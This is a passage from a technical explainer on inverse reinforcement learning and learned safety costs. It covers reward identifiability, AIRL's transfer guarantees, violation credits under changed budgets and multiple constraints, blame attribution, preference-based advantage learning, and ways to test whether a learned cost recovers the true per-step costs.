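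Average totals leave a further ambiguity if the learned cost may depend on the next state. Skalse and colleagues call this S′-redistribution, in which costs can move between the possible outcomes of an action as long as the expected cost stays the same. Suppose an action costs 3 whether the car stays in its lane or drifts out of it, and each outcome occurs half the time. A learned cost of 0 for staying and 6 for drifting has the same average. If worn tyres raise the chance of drifting to 90%, the true average is still 3, but the learned average becomes 5.4. Transitions that were impossible during training can have any learned cost, so if workers remove a barrier between two lanes, the old data give no information about the cost of crossing there.

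Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, looked for rewards that survive such changes. They call a learned reward disentangled if it leads to the same optimal policies as the true reward under every set of transition rules considered. Their method, AIRL, learns from an expert's behaviour and splits the learned function into two parts:

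$$f(s,s')=g(s)+\gamma h(s')-h(s).$$

The function $g$ is the reward, and $h$ is a potential that can absorb the effects of the training environment. A developer keeps $g$ and discards $h$ before training a policy in the new environment. Suppose the true reward depends only on the state, transitions are deterministic, and all states are linked. Then a perfectly trained $g$ equals the true reward up to a constant, and $h$ equals the best achievable future reward up to a constant. Two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step, or if a chain of such pairs connects them.

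The links matter because a reward that depends only on the state cannot change with the action. If one state can lead to two others, those two must have the same potential, or the shaped reward would depend on the action. On the three-state road, A leads only to B and B only to C, so the potentials need not be equal. If the car could also wait in B, one extra step there would add 1 to the true total but 4 to the learned total, so the two costs could be distinguished from their totals. Fu and colleagues mention such waiting steps as one way to satisfy the condition.

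They also state the theorem for random transitions, but their proof then needs the further condition that actions have different effects. Suppose instead that every action in a state leads to one of two other states with equal probability. Potentials of 1 and −1 for those states average to 0 under every action, so the shaped reward still doesn't depend on the action.

The remaining constant does not change how policies rank when all episodes have the same length, but it can make a drive that is within a fixed budget appear to exceed it, or the reverse. *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the same guarantee for AIRL, also up to a constant and for a true reward that depends only on the state.

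Fu and colleagues tested the idea by learning a reward in one environment and training a new policy with it in another:

- In small random environments with 16 states and four actions, the state-only version recovered the true reward and transferred perfectly. A version that could also depend on the action learned a shaped reward, and after transfer its policy was only slightly better than random.
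- In a maze with a relocated wall, only the state-only version of AIRL consistently reached the goal. The rewards that also depended on the action encouraged the old route, which the wall now blocked.
- When the researchers disabled two legs of a simulated four-legged robot, the state-only version learned a new way to crawl forwards and scored 130. Training on the true reward scored 316, while reusing an imitation policy from the original robot scored −59.

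The restriction lowered performance in a HalfCheetah task where the environment did not change. The state-only version scored 892, while the version that could depend on the action scored 1,840. Safety costs may depend on actions too, since hard braking can be dangerous in a state where gentle braking is not.

RLSF's cost transferred successfully from the Point robot to Doggo, which shows that a learned safety cost can still work after a large change. This result is also consistent with the theory, because the cost depended on the surroundings, which stayed the same.

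Some changes to the environment may affect violation credits less than they affect RCI's credits. RCI uses forecasts of the final outcome, which depend on how the car usually continues. If TraCeS had a label for every prefix, a perfect estimator's output would depend only on whether the budget had already been exceeded, not on the environment's transition rules. With a single label at the end, TraCeS loses this advantage. If every training drive that entered the oncoming lane went on to exceed the budget, the estimator could put all the credit on the entry. That credit would be wrong on a new road where the car can return to its lane immediately.

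### A changed budget or several constraints

A developer who knows the true costs can check old recordings against a new budget by adding up the costs, but violation credits do not allow this. The table shows perfect credits for a budget of 25, where each unsafe step has a cost of 1, the cap of 7 from TraCeS applies, and steps after the crossing get no further credit.

| Unsafe steps in the episode | Total surrogate cost | Budget 10 | Budget 25 | Budget 50 |
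|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| 20 | 0 | Reject | Accept | Accept |
| 30 | 7 | Reject | Reject | Accept |
| 80 | 7 | Reject | Reject | Reject |

The first two episodes have the same surrogate cost, but only one of them stays within a budget of 10. Only one of the last two stays within a budget of 50. Changing $d$, the required acceptance rate, would not help because $d$ controls how many episodes may exceed the old limit, not by how much.

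New labels solve the problem, and Low and colleagues used them in their test with a budget of 50. A developer can reuse old recordings, but the supervisor must judge them again. A supervisor who expects the limit to change could give graded answers from the start, such as "acceptable under a strict limit" or "acceptable only under a lenient one". Low and colleagues suggest graded labels for future work. Each boundary between grades acts as another budget, so boundaries at 10, 25 and 50 would distinguish all four episodes in the table, but they would not show whether an episode with 30 unsafe steps meets a limit of 35.

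RLSF's any-unsafe labels do not depend on the budget, so changing the budget does not make them outdated, but RLSF's errors about individual steps remain.

A single pass/fail label also merges separate constraints, for example when a supervisor limits a car to 5 swerves for safety and 10 hard accelerations to save energy.

| Drive | Swerves | Hard accelerations | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 6 | 4 | Rejected |
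| Q | 2 | 12 | Rejected |
| R | 4 | 9 | Accepted |

No combination of a non-negative per-step cost and a budget can reproduce these labels. If P and Q are both over the budget, so is their average, which has 4 swerves and 8 hard accelerations. R has the same number of swerves and one more hard acceleration, so it would be over the budget too.

TraCeS can represent such a rule because its estimator has a memory and neither count can fall. But the credits do not show which limit a drive exceeded. If engineers fit a larger battery and raise the energy limit to 15, Q becomes acceptable and P does not, yet the original labels do not distinguish the two rejections. Also, once a drive has exceeded the safety limit, the supervisor rejects every longer prefix, so the labels do not show whether the drive later exceeds the energy limit too.

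The remedy is to label each constraint separately. Gelo and colleagues' method handles only one binary constraint. They propose a separate decomposition for each constraint and note that balancing competing objectives remains an open question. The acceptance rate for each constraint must be stricter than the overall target. If 95% of drives satisfy each of two constraints, at most 5% fail each one, so at least 90% satisfy both.

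### Explanation and blame

After a rejected drive, an investigator may ask which step did the most harm, which decision was the worst, or when the drive became unacceptable. These questions have different answers for the pothole drive, which has a budget of 5. The answers in the table hold if the car could have stayed in its lane at no cost, or returned immediately after crossing.

| What the number measures | Crossing | Passing | Returning |
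|---|---|---|---|
| Harm added by the step (true cost) | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Extra cost compared with the best available choice | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Point at which the drive exceeds the budget (perfect violation credit) | 0 | 0 | 7 |

The return manoeuvre gets all the violation credit even though it was the best choice available once the car was in the oncoming lane. A developer who used the credits to decide what to repair would start with the wrong manoeuvre.

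The order of events can also decide which part of a system appears responsible. Suppose one program drives the first half of a trip and takes 20 unsafe steps, then a second program takes 6, with each unsafe step costing one unit. The budget is 25, so all the credit falls on the second program's last unsafe step. In the opposite order, it would fall on the first program's last unsafe step. True costs show that the first program caused 20 of the 26 units. They don't settle blame by themselves, because neither program alone would have exceeded the budget, but they give an investigator both facts.

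An estimator can also assign credit for a violation to a harmless step that accompanies the cause. Suppose the car always switches on its hazard lights just before it crosses into the oncoming lane, and at no other time. If the supervisor labels only complete drives, the estimator can put the whole cost on the lights and fit the labels perfectly. A policy trained on this cost might learn to cross without the lights, which would be more dangerous.

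Low and colleagues write that the peaks in their credits suggest a localised notion of "what drove rejection". They also explain that a step gets little credit if similar steps are common in accepted trajectories, and more if they are much more common in rejected ones, which describes an association. The hazard lights would lose their credit if some accepted drives used them too, or if a checkpoint fell between the lights and the crossing.

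*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) analyses a parallel error in learning from comparisons. Most methods assume that people prefer the segment with the higher total reward, but Knox and colleagues argue that people pay more attention to how good the decisions were. In their example, an agent loses one point per step until it reaches a goal. Two segments have a total of −2, but one takes the agent two steps closer to the goal and the other two steps further away. Most people would prefer the first.

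If people judge decisions in this way, the standard algorithm learns the optimal advantage instead of the reward. The optimal advantage is 0 for the best action in each state and negative for any worse one. The second row of the table shows the advantages for the pothole drive, expressed as costs. With the other steps included, they are 0, 0, 4, 2, 0, 0, the same altered costs as in the first section. They come from potential shaping, with the lowest achievable future cost as the potential. Moving back out of the oncoming lane appears to have no cost because any car in that lane has to move back eventually.

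Using the exact advantage as a reward does little harm in training, because the best possible total is 0 and only the original optimal policies achieve it. In 100 test environments, an agent learned faster with the learned advantage than with the true reward, because each step already reflected its later consequences. But faster learning does not show that the learned values are rewards. If a barrier delayed the return to the lane, the advantage of crossing would change even though its immediate cost would not.

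Errors in the learned advantage can cause more serious problems. Comparisons between segments of equal length again cannot determine a constant added to every step. If the learned rewards around some loop add up to more than 0, an agent that maximises them never finishes the task. If every loop has a negative total, the agent tries to finish even when continuing is truly optimal.

Knox and colleagues compared two ways of using the learned function in 1,080 runs, either maximising its sum over time or choosing the best-scoring action at each step. The results differed in 75 runs, and the sign of the best loop's total predicted which method did better in 73 of them. Including steps after the end of an episode, where the reward is known to be 0, reduced the problem but did not remove it. A program that judged by regret made all the preference comparisons in these tests. *Models of human preference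 for learning reward functions* (2022) provides the evidence that people judge this way, having found that a model based on regret fitted human preferences better than one based on total reward.

### Tests of a claim of recovery

The most direct way to test a claim that a learned signal recovers the true per-step costs is to compare the signal with step labels that were not used in training or in choosing settings. Accuracy can mislead in this test because most steps are safe. In an episode of 1,000 steps with 50 unsafe ones, a detector that marks only the crossing is 95.1% accurate, even though it misses 49 of the unsafe steps. Comparing unsafe steps with one another is much more informative, but the ratios of Low and colleagues do not include this comparison. For language models, researchers used expert labels on individual steps to find how often the learned scores missed the first error.

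A developer can change single steps to test whether a recovered cost depends on history or responds to harmless events that accompany unsafe ones. To test for dependence on history, the developer can place the same unsafe step after 5 earlier unsafe steps in one trajectory and after 25 in another. If the true cost depends only on the current state and action, the recovered cost must be the same in both places. This test requires no new labels, and perfect violation credits fail it. To test whether the recovered cost responds to the hazard lights, the developer can run one drive with the lights on and no crossing, and another with a crossing and no lights.

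Comparing complete drives with and without an action measures the action's total effect, including everything that happens later. Measuring the cost of the step alone requires the totals of two shorter drives, one that stops just before the step and one that stops just after it. With pass/fail labels, such a comparison is informative only when the total cost is near the budget.

Agreement between independently trained estimators is a weaker test, because a shared preference, such as a penalty on large weights, can lead them to the same answer even when many answers fit the labels. Disagreement is strong evidence against recovery. Haroon and Fleming's networks, for example, selected similar trajectories but ranked individual steps differently. A stricter version of the test would train one estimator to place costs as early as the labels allow and another to place them as late as possible.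 If both fit the labels equally well but give different step costs, the labels do not determine those costs.

Transfer tests whether the learned signal remains useful when the old cancellations no longer hold. *Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations* (2024) changes physical parameters in five simulated tasks, trains new policies from scratch on the learned reward and measures the true reward they earn. Such a test is most informative when the change would expose a plausible alternative to the true cost. On the three-state road, allowing drives to end in the oncoming lane would expose one, but repainting the lane markings would not. To test violation credits, a developer could fit the estimator to a budget of 25, freeze it and use the credits to predict which episodes would pass under a budget of 50. Recovered costs would allow that prediction without new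 labels, but even perfect violation credits could not separate an episode with 30 unsafe steps from one with 80, because both exceed 25.
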